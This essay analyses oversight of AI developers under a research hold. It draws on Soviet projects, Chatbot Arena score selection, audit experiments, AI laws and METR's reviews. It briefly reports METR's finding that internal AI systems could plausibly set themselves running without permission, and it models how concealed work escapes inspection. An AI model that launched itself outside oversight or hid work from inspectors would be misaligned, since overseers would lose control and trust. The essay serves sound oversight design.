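In August 1936 Mikhail Kaganovich, the deputy minister for heavy industry, called in the designers. One of them, Tsvetkov, had proposed a turbine three years earlier and had won an urgent decree to build it. He now told Kaganovich that he had a turbine but no boiler. Kaganovich was sarcastic and frustrated. He also said "Whatever it costs I'll pay" and offered one designer an aircraft to smash to pieces if necessary.

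Harrison attributes this to how ministries funded projects. They had limited funds and spread them over many projects in instalments, so a designer gained by understating the cost and overstating the returns until the first instalment arrived. After that, finishing the project looked cheaper than starting another, because the ministry had already spent the money. A designer with nothing to show could also blame the ministry, because the first instalment was always smaller than the sum requested.

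Kaganovich had no good way to refute this. A turbine might be late because steam flight was impossible, because the factory had made the parts badly, or because the designer needed another million rubles. Even with the archives open, Harrison declines to say which projects were badly run as well as doomed, so his evidence that designers had an incentive to exaggerate is stronger than his evidence that any particular designer lied.

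The programme ended gradually, not because of a single discovery. An attempt to install a turbine in a heavy bomber failed in 1937. Five of the remaining six projects closed in 1938 and the last had closed by 1940, probably because officials expected war and wanted weapons sooner. Harrison found no evidence that ministers had knowingly tolerated bad projects to reward loyal designers.

### Iraq's reports to itself

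In each of these cases the team wanted its principal to believe the work was succeeding. By contrast, Iraq's government spent 1991 to 2003 trying to persuade foreign inspectors that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how sanctions were unlikely to be lifted if the leadership revealed more about its past weapons work, and stayed in place if it kept denying that work.

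Braut-Hegghammer finds that pervasive principal-agent problems made this worse, as officials misinformed their own leaders. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its banned arsenal in 1991 and kept poor records of doing so. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected. The government then led inspectors to a large store of weapons documents on his farm and blamed him for hiding them. The accusation may have been a convenient excuse, but inspectors could not easily rule out that it was partly true.

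Outside oversight is harder when researchers mislead their organisation's leader, who might then sincerely deny that work placed on hold is continuing. Harsh penalties for the whole organisation make this more likely, because they give the researchers a reason to hide the work from management.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

For AI companies, a public equivalent of the budget report is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. A high place brings customers and press coverage. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models in April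 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March.

Picking the best score from several versions of a model rewards luck, even if all the versions are equally good, just as it does when a team runs one test ten times. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and employed several of them. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

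Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in its published reply. It pointed out that the margins of error on the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it hardly helps Arena's case, because a company that can choose which score to publish can pick one that noise has raised. If the margins of about 22 points are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 22 points too high on average.

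Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how widely the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that every company could test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

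Fresh votes remove luck, but a company that picks, from 27 versions, the one whose style voters like still has an advantage, because new voters will like that style too. In April 2025 Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Willison (2025), who reproduced the statement on his software blog, was disappointed that Arena's first response to the study did not address companies publishing only their best score.

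Yann LeCun, then a senior scientist at Meta, later said that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. If so, the results had misled Zuckerberg as well as the public, although LeCun was leaving Meta when he made these claims about his colleagues.

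The leaderboard has since changed some of its rules. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, still allows companies to test several versions anonymously, receive the results in private and withdraw a version before its score has settled. A score from private testing now counts as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after the release. Arena also removes a model if the released version differs from the one it tested before release.

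A log of every run would show an authority how many versions a team tested and how each one scored, which visitors to the leaderboard don't see. The authority could use the number of versions to allow for luck in the winner's score, and compare the scores to see whether the winner was much better than the other versions in general or only on the test the team chose to publish.

### Paying for progress that only the team can see

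Since a team's incentives affect what it reports, an authority might try to design them so that the team does best by reporting honestly. Green and Taylor work out how to do this for a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the team can see the first breakthrough, and it can't prove that it happened, but everyone can see the second because it completes the project. The team can also secretly spend the money on something it prefers, such as an unauthorised pet project.

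The simplest contract sets one deadline and pays the team if it finishes in time, with a larger reward for finishing sooner. This works well when the project needs only one breakthrough. If it needs two, a team that still lacks the first shortly before the deadline has almost no chance of achieving both in time, so it gives up and diverts the remaining money. The authority would like to cut off such a team early, but if it threatens to stop every team that reports no progress, teams without the first breakthrough will falsely claim to have made it.

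In Green and Taylor's solution, the authority guarantees funding until a soft deadline and requires no report before then. On that date it asks whether the team has made the first breakthrough. If the team says yes, it gets a short, fixed period to finish, after which funding ends. If it says no, it goes on probation, during which the authority may end the project at random at any moment. If the team reports the breakthrough during probation, it gets the same short period to finish.

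A team that has made no progress must expect to get as much from admitting it as from claiming progress. Suppose a team that claims progress gets six more months of funding, while a team that admits it has none goes on probation, where the authority ends projects at a rate of one sixth per month. A team with no progress can then divert six months of money if it lies and six months on average if it tells the truth, so it gains nothing by lying.

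A team that has made the first breakthrough is better off reporting it. If each breakthrough takes a hard-working team six months on average, a team that reports the first and is guaranteed six months for the second has about a 63% chance of finishing. If it kept quiet and went on working under probation, it would have only a 50% chance of finishing before the authority stopped it. A team without the breakthrough also has a reason to keep working, because time on probation doesn't reduce the six months it would get for the second stage.

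The reports stay honest because claiming progress has a downside for the team. Richter's claims brought him more money and no deadline for producing usable power. Under Green and Taylor's contract, a claim of success would have started the countdown to a deadline. Green and Taylor also find that the principal gains from attaching a small cost to filing a progress report, and that keeping the team ignorant of its own progress makes matters worse.

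The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It requires the authority to keep its word about both the guaranteed money and the random endings, but a minister may find it awkward to explain that a laboratory was closed at random. The team in the model cares only about money. Most importantly, it has no reason to hide a breakthrough, because reporting one never leads to restrictions.

For a team near a capability threshold, the authority would have to reward the unwelcome report instead. Suppose avoiding a hold is worth 100 to A, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed result. If it does, A loses the 100 and a further 200 as a penalty. Concealment then has an expected value of 90 minus 20, or 70, so the authority must offer A at least 70 for an honest report, perhaps as guaranteed computing for other work. If the chance of discovery rises to one in three, the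 expected value of concealment falls to zero and the authority need not offer anything.

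## Do inspections or outside complaints find more?

An authority can improve its chance of discovering concealed work by sending its own people to look, which political scientists call police-patrol oversight. It can also set rules that make it easy for others to complain, then act on their complaints, which they call fire-alarm oversight.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" for two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In a police patrol, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. Critics saw little of this and concluded that Congress had neglected its duty and lost control of the agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had mostly chosen fire alarms, which give citizens and interest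 groups access to information about an agency's decisions and ways to challenge them. A lack of hearings might therefore only mean that nobody had complained.

McCubbins and Schwartz explain the choice largely by legislators' self-interest. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, which wins them no gratitude, and because they see only a sample, they miss many decisions that did harm their voters. A complaint brings them a voter they can help, and the person complaining does much of the work of finding the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz also thought alarms did the job better. Laws often state their goals vaguely, so a legislator reading an agency's files may not be able to tell whether the agency has broken the law. A complaint shows who was hurt and gives Congress a chance to clarify what it meant.

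Most of these advantages depend on the violation hurting somebody who notices. If A breaks its hold and trains a model to do AI research, nobody outside A suffers a loss they could identify, at least until the model is in use. The few outsiders who might notice, such as a processor supplier or a rival team, have their own interests.

### When to believe a complaint

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models what an overseer can learn from informed outsiders when it lacks the resources to investigate for itself. In the model, an outsider tells the overseer whether an agency's proposal is better or worse for the overseer than the status quo. With probability *v*, someone then reveals the truth, and an outsider who lied incurs a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for lying is *t* × *v*.

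Suppose B accuses A of breaking its hold. The authority can check one accusation in four, and B loses 40 if a check shows the accusation is false, so the average penalty for a lie is 10. B profits from a lie only in the three cases in four where nobody checks, so it has no reason to lie unless the authority's action against A would be worth more than about 13 to B. The authority can therefore believe the accusation if B could expect only a small share of A's processors, worth perhaps 5. If B could expect to take over A's whole programme, it could gain by lying, so the accusation may be true or false.

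Lupia and McCubbins find three other conditions that help an overseer learn from an alarm. The first is the possibility of verification, which also makes the penalty work. The second is that an informed person spends a lot of money or effort, since people rarely do that over a trivial matter. The third is that the person raising the alarm wants the same outcome as the overseer. No single condition is essential, except in a few extreme cases, but an overseer with none of them learns nothing from the alarm. If it also lacks the resources to investigate, it has in effect handed the decision to the agency.

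An authority can check one outsider's complaint by asking a second outsider who would enjoy exposing the first. But there may be nobody else to ask about what happened inside a team's laboratory, and the authority would then have to send an inspector. An authority that gave up inspections to save money would therefore find outside complaints harder to believe.

People who raise alarms nearly always have a stake in the matter. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that they are the groups a decision affects, and that their views will usually be more extreme than those of the legislature or the agency. But she adds that legislators generally know which way each group leans. They know, for example, what the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, and the National Coal Association each want from an air quality rule. An AI authority could use the same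 kind of knowledge. It would learn much more from a complaint about A by one of A's investors than from the same complaint by campaigners who oppose all AI research.

Bias also determines which violations produce complaints. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review work by the economist Canice Prendergast on officials who grant or refuse benefits. People who are wrongly refused a benefit will complain, but people who wrongly receive one will not, just as students don't protest when a teaching assistant marks them too generously. Forbidden progress at A could easily go unreported for the same reason. Customers would get a better product and investors would get a more valuable company, so neither would have any reason to complain to the authority.

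Cameron and Gordon also describe a study of American appeals courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine. A judge whose views are too extreme will dissent too often, over departures the Supreme Court would rather let pass, and the Court may start to ignore the dissents.

### Village roads in Java

The best direct comparison of inspections with local participation is a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007). Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme paid for the work, typically with a grant of about $8,800, and a team of villagers bought the materials and hired the labour.

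Each project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. In 283 of the villages, Olken raised this to essentially 100%. These villages learned of the audit after winning their funds but before starting to build, and they knew the auditors would read out the results at a public meeting.

Olken estimated the missing money without relying on the auditors, by comparing what each village said it had spent with what its road should have cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each road, measured the layers of material and worked out how much the village had used. Other surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also built four short test roads, where he knew nobody had stolen anything, to measure normal losses.

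The gap was 27.7% in villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in villages with them. The estimated reduction was about 5 to 8.5 percentage points for the road alone, depending on the statistical method, and about 9 points by every method for the road together with its culverts and walls. Most of the auditors' visits came after the engineers had taken their measurements. Villages that had already received a visit did no better than villages still waiting for one, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction.

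Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly poor procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without proper tenders. Hardly any of it would have supported a prosecution, because a missing receipt doesn't prove theft. Villages that the auditors marked down for poor administration did tend to have more money missing, so the auditors weren't simply incompetent or corrupt. Olken estimated that the audits cut the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years and had more to fear from a bad report.

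The audits may also have shifted some misconduct into hiring, which auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road. Overall, only 30% of households had someone working on it. The relatives might have been more reliable workers, though Olken found some signs of favouritism.

Olken separately tested whether ordinary villagers could do the monitoring. In some villages, his staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the builders accounted for the money. In others, they attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation. The invitations alone raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers who received forms returned about 140 completed ones per meeting. Missing money fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

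Invitations cut missing labour spending by 14 to 22 percentage points, but the average effect was smaller because they did nothing about missing spending on materials, which made up much more of the budget. Villagers seem to have had enough information about the materials, since their suspicions matched the evidence on materials at least as well as the evidence on wages. But they probably had less to gain from exposing a thin layer of gravel than from exposing stolen wages, because a worker might get the wages back, while the benefit of a slightly better road would be shared with 2,500 neighbours.

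The comment forms reduced missing money by about 5 to 9 percentage points where schools handed them out. They had no effect where neighbourhood heads handed them out, apparently because the heads gave them to people who liked the project.

This is evidence for inspections over complaints, but not quite a fair test of the system that McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind. Olken's staff read a summary of the forms to the village meeting instead of sending them to an outside authority that could dispatch an auditor, and the meetings took serious action only about 3% of the time. The villages also had regular accountability meetings and a provincial complaints unit before the experiment, so Olken measured the effect of adding more participation to a system that already had some.

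### How much a laboratory resembles a road

The villages in Olken's study reported the price of materials almost perfectly, because anybody could check it with a supplier. They hid the missing money by misreporting quantities, which nobody could see once the road was finished. A research team would probably do the same, reporting its computing bill accurately because the supplier has a copy, but misstating what the processors were doing.

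An inspector at A would have more trouble finding an equivalent of the ten holes. A road stays in place with its layers unchanged after the builders leave, whereas a team can copy a model elsewhere, delete it or describe the run that produced it as something else. The engineers could also calibrate their measurements on a road they knew had been built honestly, but no one has a frontier laboratory known to be honest to compare with A. As Holmström pointed out, research projects differ so much that even an honest one would be a poor standard for the next.

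Punishment also works differently. A village head feared public embarrassment and a lost election, which would matter little to a secret team with an appointed leader. And researchers who stop a forbidden experiment keep what they learned from it, unlike an official who returns stolen money.

The finding on wages should carry over more easily, because it concerns what motivates people to complain. An authority that wants complaints could try to ensure that hidden work causes someone a specific loss. For example, if both teams shared one pool of processors, staff who had to wait for a machine would have a reason to ask what was running on it.

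### Which projects to inspect

Olken's auditors went to every village in the audit group. An authority that can't inspect everything has to choose, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) show how much the choice can matter in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where many factories broke strict pollution rules. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

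The regulator already had some idea which plants were worst and was visiting them often. Half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits went to plants regardless of these suspicions, so they found fewer extreme violators. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme violators, and the regulator suspects 20 plants, including 8 of those 10. A visit to a suspected plant then has a 40% chance of finding an extreme violator, compared with 10% for a plant picked at random.

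Using simulations from a model fitted to their experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so even rough suspicions were very useful in choosing where to inspect.

Suppose A runs 20 projects, one of which hides forbidden work, and the authority inspects four a month. If it picks them at random, it inspects the guilty project 20% of the time. If it instead uses computing records and complaints to rank the projects by suspicion, and the guilty one is in the top four 60% of the time, it inspects that project three times as often with the same number of inspections. A complaint could be useful even if nobody could prove it, because it would only have to move a project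 up the ranking.

A may work out what makes a project look suspicious and move its forbidden work into whichever project the authority finds dullest. Factories can't adapt as easily, because a factory can't easily stop being the kind that pollutes. If it could, it could hide among the half of Gujarat's plants that inspectors hardly ever visited. So the authority should keep some inspections random, even though these will usually find less. Random inspections would also show the authority how much it was missing when it chose projects by suspicion.

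### When several overseers share the job

Adding overseers doesn't necessarily lead to more inspections. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two legislative committees that supervise one agency. Each can pay for an audit, but the other soon learns whatever it finds. Each is therefore tempted to let the other pay, even though both want the same thing from the agency. The argument applies to outside complaints as well as inspections, because following up a complaint also takes time a committee could spend on something else.

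Gailmard's most surprising result is that better audits can make matters worse. In a simplified example, catching a violation is worth 100 to each of two overseers, and an audit costs 23 and succeeds 60% of the time. If one overseer is already auditing, a second audit raises the chance of catching a violation by only 24 percentage points, because it helps only in the 40% of cases where the first audit fails. That gain is worth 24 to the second overseer, which is more than the audit costs, so both audit and together they catch 84% of violations.

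If the audit improves so that it succeeds 65% of the time, a second overseer's audit would add just under 23 percentage points to the chance of catching a violation, which is no longer worth the cost. Only one overseer audits, and the share of violations caught falls to 65%. The overseers save the cost of one audit but are worse off overall.

In Gailmard's model, an overseer may also benefit privately from its own audit, such as through good publicity, which makes it less inclined to wait for another overseer to act. A central authority avoids the problem of overseers waiting for each other if it alone is responsible for inspecting A. It could easily recreate the problem by sharing the work with a ministry and an outside audit firm, since each might assume that the others had looked.

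### How often the inspector must come

Suppose A gains 10 each month from hidden work. If the authority catches it, A loses that month's gain and pays a penalty of 40. With a chance *p* of detection, A can expect

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*.

This falls to zero when *p* is 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, so the authority needs at least a 20% chance of catching A each month to deter it. If inspectors recognise hidden work only half the time when they examine the right project, the authority needs to inspect that project in 40% of months.

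The assumption that A loses its gain when caught favors the authority, since researchers keep what they have learned. If A keeps the 10 and pays only the penalty, the detection chance has to be 25%, which requires inspections every other month. The result depends even more on how much A values the work. If A's researchers valued it at 100 rather than 10, the authority would need a detection chance of 71%, even if A lost the whole gain when caught. An inspector who misses half of what is there can't provide that by coming every month, so the authority would have to inspect monthly and also raise the penalty from 40 to at least 100.

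If deterrence fails, the authority still wants to catch A before the work is finished. Suppose again that it inspects four of A's 20 projects each month, chosen at random, and that inspecting the guilty project exposes it half the time. The monthly chance of detection is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If the outcomes are independent from month to month, a guilty project goes undetected for a year with probability 0.9¹², or 28%, so the authority catches 72% of year-long projects. If better tools let A finish the same work in six months, the authority catches only 47% with the same monthly inspections.

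| Length of hidden project | Chance of catching it with 4 inspections a month | Inspections a month needed for a 72% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 72% | 4 |
| 6 months | 47% | about 8 |
| 3 months | 27% | about 14 |
| 1 month | 10% | impossible, even inspecting all 20 |

An authority that set its inspection schedule when research was slow would have to inspect about twice as often each time the speed of research doubled. Monthly inspections are not enough for a project that takes a month, because an inspector who looks at every project once still misses half of what is hidden.

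Shorter projects are also harder to deter. Suppose A gains its 10 only when the project is finished, and forfeits that gain and incurs a penalty of 40 if the authority catches it before then. To deter A, the chance of detection over the whole project has to reach 20%. With a monthly chance of 0.1, a three-month project isn't worth the risk to A, but a two-month project, with a 19% chance of detection, is barely worth it.

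Even these figures are too optimistic if inspectors' mistakes aren't independent. An inspector who overlooked something in March because A had disguised it well will probably overlook it again in April. Suppose inspectors always recognise half of all hidden projects and never recognise the other half. Four random inspections a month would then catch 47% of year-long projects instead of 72%, and adding more inspections could never raise that above half.

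## What does an inspector need in order to see the truth?

An inspector needs a right to look, independence, freedom to publish and competence. Without the first three, A's managers could keep the inspector away from the relevant project, give the inspector a financial reason to reach a favourable verdict, or forbid the inspector to repeat what the files contain. Competence matters because more visits won't help an inspector who can't recognise forbidden work.

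Suppose a research team is hiding forbidden work, and an inspector has an 80% chance of getting access to it, a 50% chance of recognising it, a 90% chance of reporting it honestly and a 70% chance of getting the report past the team's lawyers. Every step must succeed, so the authority finds out only 25% of the time. Perfect honesty would raise that to just 28%, while a 90% chance of recognising the work would raise it to 45%.

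### A right to look

Regulators normally first establish that an activity falls within their powers, then demand the records, compare them with the rules and enforce the rules. They get stuck at the first step when a company uses a model only internally, because they need the company's information to show that the law applies, but can't demand it until they have shown that. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes this circularity. Released models are easier for regulators because customers, rival firms and journalists can all see them.

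The problem is worst in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for their code, training data and model weights, but officials could send that request only to a company they already knew about. The main sanction is a ban on releasing the model, which would not deter a company that never meant to release it. Such a company could ignore the law for years, and officials would probably find out only if an insider told them.

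California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose rules on internal models are nearly identical, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out how companies can meet them.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover internal models? | Partly, with some duties starting at "extensive" use, which the law doesn't define | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Probably, if the company puts the model to work in the EU, though nobody has tested this |
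| What do officials regularly receive about them? | A confidential summary of risks every quarter | The same | Mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures |
| When must a company report a serious incident? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | At any stage of the model's life, even before release |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, every two years | The code relies on other duties |

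New York's register partly solves the jurisdiction problem, because a large developer has to identify itself before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. But the register lists only companies and does not list their internal models. European officials receive detailed test results only when a company puts a model on the market. California and New York require summaries instead of test data, and neither law gives officials a technical means of checking the summaries.

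Companies also have a lot of influence over when a changed model needs a fresh assessment. Suppose A's engineers improve an internal model by 1% every working day for three months, and A regards a 1% change as trivial. A reports nothing along the way, and the model ends up about 80% better. In California or New York, a quarterly summary written by A itself would then be due.

The authority over A and B is in a better position because it already knows that both teams exist, but it could still have the same problem with individual projects. Suppose its rules let it inspect only projects that the hold covers. To inspect A's project on coding tools, it would first have to show that the tools do AI research, which is what it wanted to find out.

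It would be better to require A to list every internal model above a stated size before anyone uses it, and to let inspectors open any entry without giving a reason. Any unlisted model above that size would then be a violation, whatever it could do. Inspectors would only have to show that the model existed and was large enough, which is much easier than proving what it was for. American nuclear regulators already do something similar. They keep inspectors on site who can see a plant's monitoring data as it comes in.

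### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Gujarat regulator whose inspections Duflo and colleagues studied also required many of the more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for strictness could expect to lose customers.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid it a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent other technicians to repeat, or "back-check", a random fifth of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended partly on how closely its figures matched the back-checks.

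Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids such as soot and dust), and many of the figures they reported were just below it. In fact, 59% of factories exceeded the limit. Auditors passed about 93 of every 100 factories, and at least 52 of those should have failed, so more than half of the passes were wrong.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Factories cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incentives seem to matter more than which firms are honest.

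Because the researchers changed all the parts at once, their results don't show how much each contributed, but the parts probably reinforce each other. For example, if a false pass earns an auditor 30 in future business and back-checks expose one false pass in five, the auditor must lose at least 150 when caught to make false passes unprofitable. If somebody else assigns the auditor's next job at random, a false pass brings in no future business, and a small penalty is enough unless the factory offers a bribe.

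The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The deadline for hiring is 31 December 2026, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The other dated commitments include forming an internal safety team and announcing a plan for technical controls, but none provides for a second auditor to check the first.

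*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

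The Gujarat reforms would be harder to copy for AI laboratories. Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable auditors, and only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Anthropic argues that the money for central payment should eventually come from a fund with several contributors or from government, but neither arrangement exists yet, so it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

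METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, takes no payment for its risk assessments. But according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies give it access to models and free use of them, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. METR couldn't easily replace these if a company withdrew them.

Inspectors can have social as well as financial ties to the laboratories they inspect. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. This is a fair criticism of the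 arrangement, though it doesn't show that METR has softened any particular finding. The field is also so small that a rule against all such ties might exclude most of the people who understand the models.

Back-checks look like the easiest reform to borrow. An authority could choose a fifth of an evaluator's findings at random and have a second evaluator, with the same access, repeat the work from the original records. The first evaluator would have a reason to be careful even if the two knew each other socially. But they couldn't settle a disagreement by taking another reading from the chimney, as Gujarat's technicians did.

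### Knowing what to ask for

An auditor in Gujarat had a legal limit to check against, and needed a working instrument and a reason to report its readings honestly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI auditing has no equivalent yet. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore considers talk of verifying and auditing premature, given the state of the science.

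Some of what an inspector at A needs to know is a simple question of fact, such as whether A trained a model after the date of the hold. But deciding whether the model counts as one that does AI research takes judgement, and an auditor hired to check boxes would probably accept A's answer.

A competent reader can find flaws in a report's evidence and reasoning, as METR did in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's February risk report had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) read the report along with some non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said the report had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it completely.

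METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported that conclusion. An auditor who checked only that the survey had taken place and that the conclusion was right would have missed the faults, which were in how the report got from the survey to its conclusion. Finding them took someone who had run similar surveys and knew how unreliable the answers can be.

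An inspector's competence also shows in its follow-up questions. SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, reviewed the chemical and biological section of the same February report. It received the unedited text and 110 pages of extra material, then asked Anthropic more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic answered them but kept the right to veto or redact the review. A team with something to hide might delay its answers, so an authority should probably set a deadline for replies.

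### Inspectors on the factory floor

An embedded inspector is an outside examiner who works inside an organisation and has standing access to its systems and staff. The Soviet army had embedded inspectors in the arms factories for decades. These military representatives examined weapons before the army accepted them. Harrison and Simonov (2000) describe the system between the world wars in *Voenpriemka* ("military acceptance").

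Representatives could refuse faulty goods, which mattered to managers who had a plan to fulfil. They caught defective weapons because they could examine and test them directly. If a gun jammed on the firing range, they could see the defect regardless of what the factory had reported.

The army's representatives had more trouble finding out what weapons cost. The army wanted the true cost of production so that it could bargain over prices, but the figures were in the factory's accounts, and managers resisted handing them over. Although the representatives were on site every day with the army's authority behind them, managers could still keep the costs largely secret. Inspecting an AI laboratory seems more like checking the accounts than testing the guns, because an inspector can test the model that the team hands over but has to rely on the team's own records to learn what else it has trained.

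Managers also tried to win the representatives over. Housing and consumer goods were scarce in the Soviet Union, and a factory could offer them, along with bonuses, to a cooperative officer. Even without favours, a representative had to get along with the people he saw every day. The army's own priorities also discouraged strict inspection, since it needed weapons by a certain date and might be unhappy with an officer who rejected half of them.

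An authority could reduce the temptation by paying and housing its inspectors itself and by moving them regularly between A and B. But if an inspector needs three months to learn how a team works and moves on after six, they are fully effective for only three months of each posting. The inspector would also arrive at B knowing A's secrets, which would give both teams a respectable reason to object.

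### What four companies let METR see

In a pilot between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI systems inside the companies could set themselves running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation very hard to stop.

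METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about METR's terms with the companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

However, any company could leave without public notice, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. An overseer can therefore learn much less from a company's silence. If the public had known from the start which companies were taking part, a company that left would have looked as though it had something to hide. Four companies stayed, but a reader of the report can't tell whether a fifth left after a bad result or never joined, much as the authority couldn't tell whether A had hidden a test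 score or never run the test.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without notice. That was probably a reasonable way to keep the report readable, but it left METR to decide what readers would have found important.

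METR also chose to hold back some claims. It needs good working relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't defend well and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may simply be fair in a public report. But an authority choosing which of A's projects to inspect next would also want to hear weakly supported suspicions, since even these can improve the choice, and a comparison between A and B might be the most useful thing an inspector could give it.

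### A veto that Anthropic didn't use

METR's next published review of Anthropic's risk report was done under worse terms and had harsher findings. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither, and the three say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks before publication.

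Anthropic had concluded that, as of 15 July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The internal version included examples of worrying behaviour, and of how the company's monitoring had responded, that the public version left out. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than an outsider would have guessed and recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. An equally expert reader who saw only the public version could have come away too reassured.

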